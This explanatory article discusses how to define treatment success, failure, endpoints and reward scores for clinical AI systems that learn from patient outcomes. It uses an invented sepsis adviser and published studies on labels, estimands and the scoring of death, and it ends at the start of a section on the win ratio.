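# Defining treatment success and failure for clinical AI systems that learn from outcomes

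## How a clinical AI system learns from patient outcomes

A clinical AI system is software that takes in information about a patient and gives doctors or nurses an output such as a risk estimate, a diagnosis, an outline around a tumour or advice on a dose. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to past examples and then applies it to new patients.

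Some developers keep revising the model after hospitals start using it, based partly on what happens to patients after care, such as death, recovery, disability or readmission. Someone has to decide which of these outcomes count as success, which count as failure, and how much evidence justifies changing the model's advice. A poor decision can make care worse while the system's own scores improve.

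As an example, an invented hospital admits 1,000 patients a year with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Of these, 200 (20%) die within 90 days. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which doctors try to restore with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that work mostly by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors also monitor lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds up points for the failure of six organ systems, giving a total from 0 (no failure) to 24 (the worst). The hospital's program, the sepsis adviser, uses these measurements to recommend how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and doctors can overrule it.

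### One turn of the cycle

Take a woman of 68 who arrives with pneumonia and low blood pressure.

1. The adviser receives her condition as numbers: blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score, age and whatever else the record holds. If a doctor notices that she looks grey and does not write it down, that observation never reaches the program.
2. The adviser produces its advice. A system's rule for which treatment to advise for a patient in a given state is its policy, and here the policy yields a little fluid and an early vasopressor.
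3. The doctor decides. She gives more fluid than the adviser proposed and starts the vasopressor an hour later. The record has to show what the patient received as well as what the adviser proposed, or a later analysis will credit the result to the wrong treatment.
4. The hospital records the outcome. For this it needs an endpoint, which is an outcome defined exactly enough to count, with a method and a time of measurement. "Survival" is an outcome. "Alive 90 days after admission, according to the death register" is an endpoint.
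5. A program turns the endpoint into a number. If the number is the recorded value from which a prediction model trains (0 for alive, 1 for dead), it is a label. If it tells a learning system how good the result was (say +1 for survival and −1 for death), it is a reward.
6. The developers revise the model by running the training again with the new records added. One patient changes almost nothing; a year's admissions may change a good deal.
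7. Somebody compares the new version with the old one and approves it or turns it down.
8. The new version goes into use. The next patient with the same numbers may get different advice, and her outcome will later enter the training data in turn, so that the system's advice changes the outcomes from which it learns (a feedback loop).

The cycle is slow because a 90-day endpoint isn't known until day 90. At 1,000 admissions a year, about 250 more patients will have arrived by then.

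In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) used stored records to simulate the second half of this cycle. The paper describes a set of software modules, also called AEGIS, for deciding whether a revised model may go into use. The researchers trained a conventional model to predict sepsis from public intensive-care data, then retrained it ten times, adding a batch of records each time. They tested every version on the same 4,067 held-out patients. For five rounds, the new records came from the same hospital as the old ones, and the model's sensitivity (the share of true sepsis cases it detects) stayed between 0.74 and 0.75. The software approved all five of these versions.

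In the seventh round, sensitivity fell to 0.702. That was above the absolute floor but 0.021 below the first version's 0.723, and the researchers had allowed a drop of only 0.015, so the software referred that version to clinicians. These engineered tests, which used illustrative thresholds, show that the routing works as designed, but they are not evidence that any patient would do better.

### Prediction models, treatment policies and learning during use

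The model in that rehearsal was a prediction model, which estimates how likely something is, for example that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within 90 days, and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. Developers retrain it on labels because conditions change. The European heart-surgery score EuroSCORE went out of date quickly as surgical results improved, yet its successor came about 13 years after the original, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) noted in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, is updated every year. Such regular updates were unusual when Jenkins and colleagues wrote, as most developers fitted a model once and revised it rarely and at arbitrary times.

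A treatment policy, such as the sepsis adviser, goes further because it picks the action. The adviser's developers used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from past records without trying new actions on patients. The program uses thousands of recorded sequences (state, dose, later state, reward) to search for the rule that should bring the highest total reward. Each record shows only the result of the treatment the patient had, so what another dose would have done is a question about cause and effect. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers of any system that recommends treatment should treat this as a causal question from the start. They recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how a new one would have performed, and they describe such methods as largely unknown or under-used in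 clinical AI.

Some models keep learning while in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, defines continual machine learning in its glossary as a model's ability to adapt by taking in new data over time while retaining what it had learned before. A locked model, by contrast, stays fixed in use until its maker releases a new version. At the extreme, a continual learner changes after every patient. It would then adapt sooner when the patients change, but it would be hard to test because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, each version could be tested only on the next patient. Two patients with identical measurements could also get different answers a week apart.

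*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, describes a hypothetical sepsis algorithm that receives updates during a trial. If a periodic analysis suggested harm in one group of patients, the investigators would switch the algorithm off for that group, retrain it on the data collected in the meantime, and then turn it back on.

Most clinical AI models in use are locked. The FDA described the AI software it had authorised up to 2019 as typically locked, and in 2026 Afdideh and colleagues still called marketed devices "generally locked". Regulation explains much of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged, so a later change generally needs a new submission. In the European Union, a change may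 also require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) attributes many manufacturers' choice of a static model to the resulting paperwork and cost.

A US manufacturer can avoid some of the resubmissions with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the regulator authorises in advance and which sets out the changes a device may undergo and the tests each change must pass. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A device with a plan is usually still a locked device that changes in steps. One example is Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) reports that, under Fibresolve's plan, the retrained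 version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears).

Learned treatment policies are harder to count. The nearest figure comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). It linked 34 registered trials to authorised AI devices, and 3 of those trials concerned treatment guidance of any sort, whether or not it was learned from outcomes. Most work on learned treatment policies appears to be research on stored records. Counts of medical devices also leave out some advisory software, because US law does not treat a program as a medical device if it meets certain criteria, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

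The sepsis adviser, then, is a policy learned offline and locked between releases. It learns once a year, when its developers retrain it.

### Why the definition of success comes first

Training raises the score. It has no other aim, so any gap between the score and the patient's interest goes straight into the advice.

Suppose the hospital compares two treatment plans, A with more early fluid and B with less fluid and an earlier vasopressor. It does so in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups differ otherwise only by luck. The invented results, with luck set aside, are these:

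| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths in hospital | 80 (16%) | 85 (17%) |
| Deaths after discharge, by day 90 | 30 | 5 |
| All deaths by day 90 | 110 (22%) | 90 (18%) |

If the reward depends on leaving hospital alive, the adviser will increasingly recommend plan A. Once all 1,000 patients a year receive plan A, hospital deaths fall from 165 to 160, and the quality report shows a small improvement. But deaths by day 90 rise from 200 to 220, whereas plan B would have reduced them to 180. A larger trial would not correct the choice, because it would only strengthen the evidence that plan A reduces hospital deaths.

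This is also why the choice of outcome measure has to come before the results. A manufacturer who had seen the whole table could claim success for plan A by reporting hospital deaths or for plan B by reporting 90-day deaths, and both claims would be arithmetically true.

Faulty labels do similar damage. In the last round of the AEGIS rehearsal, the researchers added 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted labels and measurements, and the retrained model's sensitivity fell to 0.428, meaning it missed more than half of the sepsis cases. The software was able to reject that version because the 4,067 test patients still had correct labels. If the test set had contained the same errors, as could easily happen when training and test data come from one hospital's records, the bad version could have passed.

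Correct labels can also mislead, because only patients who were tested have them. Joshi and colleagues describe a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The true diagnosis comes from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, and only patients whose doctor ordered one have a label. The disease is less common among all patients who get an electrocardiogram, so a positive result that is usually correct for the labeled patients may often be a false alarm in the wider group.

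They propose starting with the outcome the system should improve, choosing endpoints that reflect it, and only then choosing the task, the training data and the model. Developers commonly start instead by training a model on the data at hand, then judge it by a measure such as AUROC. For a model predicting death, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A model can do very well on that measure without changing any doctor's decisions, or while making those decisions worse.

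### How many devices have faced a test on patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count them by taking all 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025, adding those in a radiology catalogue, and removing duplicates. A program searched PubMed, the database of medical papers, for each device's name alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Another program extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices, and the researchers used those numbers to find the trials' registry entries and any publications.

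Thirty-four devices (2.5%) could be linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from enrolment. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices (0.2%) had been evaluated in a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, defined as death, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life, daily functioning or symptoms.

The number is probably somewhat too low. It would miss any trial that the FDA summary doesn't mention, some summaries were not available in full, and manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. In the other direction, the researchers describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their own table of designs lists 4 as retrospective. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general. But only an enormous undercount would change the conclusion,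 which an earlier count also supports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared through 2023, only 6 of which reported a randomised trial.

How much this matters depends on the device. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices, and accuracy is a fairly reasonable measure for software that marks a possible fracture on a scan, because several more decisions come between the scan and the patient's recovery. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program that advises on treatment. Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in as their primary endpoint, and 3 measured process, such as workflow efficiency. A trial of the sepsis adviser would belong with the 28 if its primary endpoint were blood pressure, but with the remaining 3 if it were survival at 90 days.

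## Which outcomes count as success or failure

Choosing survival rather than blood pressure as the endpoint does not determine how to interpret a death, which may be evidence about one patient, a treatment policy, or a change to that policy.

### One patient, many patients and a new version

In the invented trial, plan B had the lower death rate at 90 days (18% against 22%), but 90 people on plan B still died and 390 on plan A survived. If a doctor compares one randomly chosen patient from each plan, both live or both die in about 68% of pairs, so the comparison favours neither plan. In about 18% of pairs, only the plan B patient lives. In the remaining 14%, only the plan A patient lives, and the comparison favours the wrong plan.

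A patient's condition at day 90 shows whether she did well, but whether her doctors treated her well depends on what they knew at the time and what they did about it. A doctor can give the right antibiotic within the hour and choose a sensible dose of fluid, and the patient can still die of pneumonia. Another doctor can overlook a falling blood pressure all night, and the patient can still walk out a week later. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for the habit of judging a decision by its result. Training on rewards also judges decisions by their results, one patient at a time, and the effects of luck average out only over large numbers of patients.

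Judging a procedure requires an outcome rate over many patients and something to compare it with. A revision should be compared with the version it would replace. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and 22% die without the AI adviser, 18% with its current version and 19% with a revised one. A developer who compared the revised version only with having no adviser would report a success, but installing it would cause ten more deaths a year than keeping the current version.

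### Why failure needs its own definition

The easy way to define failure is as any outcome other than success. Suppose success means that a patient is alive at day 90 and manages daily life as well as before the illness. In one year, 200 of the hospital's 1,000 patients die, 550 meet this definition, 180 survive with a new disability, and 70 survive but nobody finds out how they are. Counting all 450 who aren't known successes as failures gives a success rate of 55%.

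The next year the hospital employs a nurse to telephone survivors, and the condition of only 10 remains unknown. The patients fare exactly as before, with 200 deaths and recovery in three-quarters of the survivors whose condition is known. But known recoveries rise to 595, which raises the success rate to 59.5%. If the developers released a new version of the adviser that year, it would seem to have caused the increase, which actually came from the nurse's phone calls.

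Those 450 patients need at least three separate descriptions. Some suffered unacceptable harm, meaning an injury that the treatment may have caused and that somebody decided in advance not to tolerate. Vasopressors can starve fingers and toes of blood, and too much fluid can collect in the lungs. Others had no benefit, because the treatment did nothing that mattered to them. For the rest, nobody can judge the result. (Transfers to other hospitals are a common cause.)

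Evidence of harm is a reason for the hospital to withdraw a version of the system, while a lack of benefit is only a reason to keep the old version. Results that nobody can judge are a reason to collect better data before deciding either way. Harm can also occur alongside success. A woman who survives septic shock but loses three fingers to the vasopressor should be counted under both, which a single success-or-failure label doesn't allow.

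### Comparing the outcomes that matter to patients

Survival is a useful measure of success because almost everyone wants it and a death register records it reliably. But it doesn't measure how well patients live afterward, so the hospital has other outcomes to consider.

| Outcome | A possible endpoint for the sepsis adviser | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Alive 90 days after admission | Treats every surviving patient alike |
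| Physical and mental function | Score on a questionnaire about daily tasks and memory at day 90 | Needs an estimate of function before the illness, and the dead have no score |
| Symptoms | Breathlessness and pain, as the patient rates them | The sickest patients often cannot answer |
| Time at home | Days alive and at home in the first 90 | Depends on family help and care-home places as well as health |
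| Agreement with the patient's goals | Whether the treatment given matched what the patient had asked for | Somebody has to ask, and write down the answer |

Time at home looks like the most convenient of these outcomes after survival, because a computer can count the days. It also suits many patients, though not all. In *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement*, a study of 138 older adults receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York, 56% said they would most like to die at home, but 16% said home was where they would least like to die.

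Whether care matched the patient's goals is the hardest outcome to get data on. *Deficits in Identification of Goals and Goal-Concordant Care After Sepsis Hospitalization* (Taylor, Kowalkowski and colleagues, 2021) reported shortfalls both in finding out what sepsis patients wanted and in giving care that matched it. Developers can't train a system on goals that nobody recorded, so they are probably tempted to fall back on survival as the outcome.

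### When a patient chooses comfort care

A man of 84 with advanced heart failure arrives with sepsis. He accepts antibiotics, fluid and a vasopressor. On the second day he is no better, and he tells his doctor he wants no more of this treatment. The team stops the vasopressor, treats his pain and breathlessness, and gets him home, where he dies on day 5 with his daughter beside him.

Under the rule "death is failure", his record ends with a reward of −1. The reward would also have been −1 if the team had ignored his decision and he had died in intensive care on day 12. A few more weeks on machines might have led to a reward of +1 if they had kept him alive past day 90. A program trained on many such records will tend to treat stopping a vasopressor as a mistake, because it cannot distinguish a patient's decision from a doctor's error unless the records do.

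His preference is not unusual. When asked about serious illness with limited time left, 54% of the patients in the palliative care study put quality of life above extending it, 39% gave the two equal weight, and only 3% put extending life first. These patients were already receiving palliative care, so they probably lean further towards quality than people who arrive at a hospital with sepsis.

In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Rubin, Buehler and Halpern surveyed 180 hospital patients with serious illnesses, a group closer to the sepsis adviser's patients. Each patient rated conditions on a five-point scale from worse than death to much better than death. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 124 patients (69%) rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 121 (67%) gave those ratings to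 depending on a breathing tube to live, and 97 (54%) gave them to needing care round the clock. More than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death.

Rubin's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives good reasons not to take these answers literally. The questions, put to patients at the university's hospital, named one impairment at a time, and a patient who hears "incontinence" may picture a general collapse. Most respondents did not have the condition they were asked about, and people adapt to things they once thought unbearable. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds that people who call a state worse than death would not necessarily refuse treatment in it.

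Whether people consider a health state worse than death also depends on the circumstances. *Does context matter?* reports how people in three countries valued health states described by a standard questionnaire. The British sample rated 12.2% of the states worse than being dead, and 24.6% when people imagined having three months to live with limited support. With the same change, the share roughly doubled in Australia and nearly tripled in Ireland. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) describes interviews with 29 seriously ill older adults. The features that most often made a state worse than death for them were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to keep up human connections, and hospital databases rarely have a field for either.

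So the survey is evidence against the rule that every death scores below every survival, though it does not justify a rule that incontinence scores below death. For the 84-year-old man, the sensible test is whether he got what he asked for, which was to stop treatment, have his symptoms controlled and be at home.

If a death after comfort care counts as a success under that test, a hospital can turn failures into successes by recording a comfort-care decision a few hours before each death. The record needs to include at least the date of the decision, who made it and what the patient said.

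### Who may set the priorities

Only a patient, or someone with the right to speak for them, can set the goals of their care. But the definition of success for a whole program affects thousands of people, and there is disagreement about who should set it. In *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians should lead, because data scientists can structure a dataset and build the model but cannot supply the clinical reasoning that gives an outcome its meaning. They propose that the team write down the outcome's clinical definition, its source, how and when someone confirms it, and who has the authority to assign the label. Their guide has not been empirically validated.

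The guide is right not to leave the decision to developers alone, but a doctor's priorities may differ from the patient's. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* points out that patients, clinicians, managers and regulators may each be interested in a different treatment effect. Joshi and colleagues expect clinicians and patients to define the task together with the developers, which seems better. Patients can say which results matter, clinicians can say which of those treatment could plausibly change, and statisticians can say how to count them.

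Choices that seem technical also need scrutiny. If a function score runs from 0 to 100 and the developers define recovery as 60 or more, a score of 59 counts as treatment failure. In *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting checklist for orthopaedic research, Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state and justify any such cut-off, for instance by the smallest change that patients consider worthwhile. They also ask whether the person who assessed the outcome had seen the AI's output, since that knowledge could influence a judgement such as "recovered".

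For some conditions, a hospital can start from a core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that patients, clinicians and researchers have agreed every trial in that condition should measure. Developing a set often involves surveys such as the *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials*, which asked patients and relatives, the public and health professionals to rate the importance of outcomes for COVID-19. Patients and relatives rated death highest, at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and gave respiratory failure 6.6. Professionals gave both 9.0. All three groups chose shortness of breath as the most important of the outcomes that patients report themselves.

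Such a list makes trials comparable and makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out the outcome on which its product does badly. It usually doesn't specify how many points of function are worth one death, or how much harm is too much. It also reflects the priorities of a group, so it can't show what a particular 84-year-old man wants.

### When cost stood in for health need

A developer can also choose the wrong outcome because the right one is hard to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), documented this in a commercial prediction model that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the model's scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White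 patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the help automatically, and other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they should receive it.

The model did not use race. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it predicted this cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Their health differed much more. At the threshold for automatic help, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

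The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including discrimination, a historically rooted distrust of the health system, and practical obstacles such as transport and work. Whatever the reasons, patients who receive less care have lower costs, so an accurate cost forecast understates how ill Black patients are.

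To gauge the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is an ideal, and none of the replacement labels the researchers tried came near it.

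For those trials they built three new models on the same data and in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
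| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models perform acceptably by the usual measures, and a manufacturer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The sepsis adviser's developers should consider this before relying on doctors to overrule bad advice.

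The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model's design. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

These results concern who gets selected and don't show that anybody's health improved. A count of chronic conditions also misses any that no doctor has diagnosed. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help, which can't be tested with either label. Still, the study is strong evidence that a label can cause harm even when the model predicts it well. The harm could be severe in sepsis, because with low hospital cost as the reward, a death on the first day would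 score better than a recovery after a month in intensive care.

### Stating the treatment effect exactly

Even a well-chosen outcome leaves questions open, because events after treatment begins can interrupt treatment or measurement. Drug trials address this with an estimand, a precise statement of the treatment effect to be estimated, including how the study handles such events. The standard text is guideline E9(R1) of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry agree on common rules. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the FDA's edition, calls these events intercurrent events and tells researchers to define the estimand before choosing a statistical method. It mainly covers randomised trials, but its principles extend to studies of existing records.

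An estimand has five attributes, and each outcome needs an estimand of its own. For a revision of the sepsis adviser, two of them might read:

| Attribute | Survival | Daily function |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments compared | Care with the new version's advice, which doctors may overrule, against care with the current version's advice on the same terms | The same |
| Population | Adults with sepsis and low blood pressure who had not chosen comfort care before the first advice | The same |
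| Endpoint | Alive 90 days after admission, according to the death register | Questionnaire score at day 90, from 0 (worst) to 100 |
| Handling of intercurrent events | Count the outcome even if the patient moves to comfort care or the doctor rejects the advice | The same, and a patient who dies before day 90 scores 0 |
| Summary | Difference in the percentage alive | Difference in the average score |

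The fourth row holds most of the difficulty. ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, lists five strategies in the guideline: treatment policy, hypothetical, composite, while-on-treatment and principal stratum. The treatment policy strategy counts the outcome whatever happened along the way. (The name has nothing to do with an AI system's policy.)

Leaving out patients who die after moving to comfort care is worse than counting their deaths, even though counting them may seem wrong given the case of the 84-year-old man. Suppose that 40 patients on plan A and 10 on plan B move to comfort care after treatment starts, and that all of them die. Leaving them out gives plan A 70 deaths among 460 patients (15.2%) and plan B 80 among 490 (16.3%). Plan A now looks better because it made more people so ill that they gave up on treatment.

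In a randomised trial, chance spreads patients who would want to stop treatment in any case about evenly between the groups, so their deaths largely cancel out. The reward on the old man's own record has no such correction. Ending his training record when he chose comfort care would keep the adviser from learning something false from his death, but it would also reopen the loophole, so the developers would have to watch how many records end that way under each version.

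The measured effect also depends on how often doctors follow the program's advice. Suppose the new version's advice would lower deaths by 4 percentage points if doctors always followed it, but they follow it for only 60% of patients. If the remaining patients are similar and gain nothing, the trial will show a reduction of 2.4 points. A hospital deciding whether to install the version needs this smaller figure, because its doctors will reject some advice too. The developers may also want to know the effect if doctors always followed the advice. This is harder to estimate, since doctors tend to reject advice for patients who differ from the rest. The hospital's figure can also make the program look safer than it is, because dangerous recommendations don't raise deaths if doctors catch them all.

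Death before the function test is the most awkward event because it leaves the patient's score undefined. Statisticians can try to estimate a living patient's missing score, but when a patient has died, researchers must first decide what they want to know. In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) work through a radiotherapy trial of 686 patients whose cancer had spread and was pressing on the spinal cord. By week 8, 267 had died and another 171 had no quality-of-life score, which left 248 with one. Pham and colleagues also cite a review of trials in leading medical journals, which found that readers could work out how a trial had handled death less often than they could for any other event, in many cases because the trial had excluded the patients who died.

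Leaving out patients who died can make a plan that saves more people look worse. Suppose plan A's 390 survivors average 70 points for function. Plan B would have saved the same 390 people, with the same scores, plus 20 frail people who average 29. Plan B's 410 survivors therefore average 68, so a comparison of survivors makes it look 2 points worse, although it left nobody worse off.

The principal stratum strategy considers only patients who would survive under either plan, and here it shows no difference. In practice, nobody can identify these patients, because each patient receives only one plan, so the estimate depends on assumptions. The composite strategy counts death as part of the endpoint. If patients who die score 0, plan A averages 54.6 over all 500 patients and plan B averages 55.8, so plan B does better.

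Pham and colleagues describe two other strategies. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the scores would have been if nobody had died, but they doubt that this is well defined. A while-alive strategy uses scores from before death, such as the last one, which in sepsis might come from a day when the patient was on a ventilator.

For the adviser, the composite strategy seems the most defensible because it keeps every patient in the comparison and credits plan B with the 20 extra survivors. It also requires someone to assign death a score. Pham and colleagues use 0 in their example, mention a negative value as an alternative, and say that the choice needs clinical judgement and input from patients. A score of 0 ranks death no better than any state of living, and many of the patients Rubin and colleagues questioned would have disagreed with that ranking.

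## Combining survival, recovery and harm in one score

When a program learns from rewards, giving death a score of 0 determines how many deaths better recovery can offset. The program can rank policies only by a single number. If one dose of vasopressor saves slightly more patients and another gets survivors off machines sooner, it can't rank the two until someone puts survival and recovery on the same scale. Medicine has no built-in score as games do, and *Reward the Reward Designer*, by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, argues that designing one is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in clinical care.

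The most direct solution is a weighted sum. For the sepsis adviser it might be:

score = 50 × (1 if alive at day 90) + 1 × (days free of organ support) − 10 × (1 if the patient lost fingers or toes)

Under these weights, an amputation lowers the score as much as ten days on a ventilator, and preventing five amputations raises it as much as keeping one patient alive, before counting any days. Weighted sums are rare in drug trials, partly because researchers have struggled to agree on the weights, according to Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*.

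Trials more often use a composite endpoint that counts whichever bad event comes first, which gives every type of event equal weight. In PARTNER, a trial of heart valves inserted through a blood vessel, this count leaves out 61 of the 144 deaths because those patients had already been readmitted to hospital. In CLEAR, a trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid, the composite improved mainly because the drug group had fewer heart attacks and procedures to reopen arteries, although it had slightly more cardiovascular deaths. *Contemporary Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia Care in the United States* (2025) notes the same problem in leg artery trials, where re-narrowing of the treated artery can be frequent enough to decide the result.

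Someone reading a trial report can look up each component of a combined score, but a learning program receives only the total. It will therefore raise that total through whichever component is easiest to improve.

### Counting days free of machines, or at home

Intensive-care researchers often combine death and recovery by counting days. The usual formula for ventilator-free days is:

- 28 minus the days on a ventilator, if the patient survives to day 28
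- 0, if the patient dies or needs a ventilator for 28 days or more

Organ-support-free days also account for treatment that supports the circulation. *Effect of P2Y12 Inhibitors on Organ Support–Free Survival in Critically Ill Patients* counted free days up to day 21 and gave −1 to anyone who died during the same hospital stay, up to day 90. *Evaluating plasma ferritin and suPAR as treatable traits for critically ill patients* explains that the REMAP-CAP trial also used −1 so that death would rank below surviving with no free days.

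Days alive and at home usually means 90 minus the days spent in hospital or in a nursing facility that wasn't already the patient's home. Under the protocol in *Effect of high-flow nasal therapy on patient-centred outcomes*, a patient who dies by day 90 scores 0, even after weeks at home. Other researchers subtract only the days after death, along with the days in hospital. *Which patients with heart failure should receive specialist palliative care?* gives the example of a patient followed for 180 days who spends 35 of them in hospital and dies on day 135, which leaves 100. A second version multiplies the remaining days by quality of life, so 100 days at 75% quality count as 75. The man of 84 who went home to die would get credit for his few days there if only the days after death were subtracted, but would score 0 under the high-flow protocol.

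These rules can give the same patient different scores. *Relevant Outcomes in Pediatric Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Studies* points out that someone who comes off the ventilator on day 10 and dies on day 20 has either 10 ventilator-free days or none, depending on how the definition is worded. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) examined 110 trials that used or planned to use a similar measure, hospital-free days. Death scored 0 in 32 trials and −1 in 3, while 16 used the actual number of days before death. One trial recorded +1, and its author didn't answer a request to explain. Another used the longest hospital stay in the data, and 57 did not specify a value.

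Scoring death as 0 can also make it equal to a very slow recovery. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* (2025) uses hospital-free days to work out which pneumonia patients should get steroids. A patient who dies scores 0, and so does one who is still in hospital on day 28. A program that learned from this score alone would treat those two outcomes as equally bad.

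The choice of average also matters, because a median can hide a difference in deaths. Serpa, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation*, reanalysed TEAM, a trial of getting ventilated patients moving early. The median, which is the middle patient's result, was 21 ventilator-free days in both groups, although 16% of the early-movement group died within 28 days, compared with 11% of the other group. Deaths count as zero ventilator-free days, and there were too few extra zeros in the early-movement group to change the median.

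Those zeros do affect the mean, but good and bad effects can cancel out. Serpa and colleagues also simulated 3,000 trials, with 300 patients per group, of a treatment that cut deaths from 20% to 15% but lengthened survivors' time on a ventilator from 5 days to 6.5. A standard test of the mean found a difference in only 5% of the trials, about as many as chance would produce if the treatment did nothing.

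### How much a death should cost

Suppose the sepsis adviser's developers have two candidate policies, unrelated to the two plans in the earlier trial. Under policy A, 20% of patients die and survivors average 18 support-free days. Under policy B, 24% die and survivors average 20. If a death scores *d*, the average scores are:

A = 0.80 × 18 + 0.20 × *d* = 14.4 + 0.20*d*

B = 0.76 × 20 + 0.24 × *d* = 15.2 + 0.24*d*

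| Score for a death | Policy A | Policy B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 15.2 | B |
| −1 | 14.2 | 14.96 | B |
| −20 | 10.4 | 10.4 | Neither |
| −40 | 6.4 | 5.6 | A |

Among 100 patients, policy B produces 80 more support-free days than policy A but also four more deaths, or 20 extra days for each extra death. Policy A therefore has the higher total score only if each death is scored below −20.

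The −1 that the trials assign to death hardly helps in setting a reward. It only places death last in a ranking, and −1,000 would do the same. But when scores are averaged, the size of the number matters, and −1 gives death very little weight against other outcomes. Developers who copy −1 from a trial protocol into a reward would therefore get a program that selects the policy with more deaths.

More data can't settle whether a death should count as much as 5 days on machines or 50, because that is a moral judgement. Hospital records show how many patients die and how long the others need machines. Surveys show what people say they would accept, but somebody still has to decide whose answers count.

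Probably few patients would accept an extra 4-in-100 chance of dying in order to come off the machines two days sooner if they survived. To reflect that preference, the score for a death must be lower than −20. But an enormous penalty would train the program to prolong life almost regardless of the consequences, even for patients like the man of 84.

Shackleton and colleagues suggest using 0 for now and call for more work with patients on the value. A value of 0 is a reasonable convention for a trial that reports deaths separately, but it seems a poor default for a reward, because the program does not receive the separate report of deaths.

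### The win ratio

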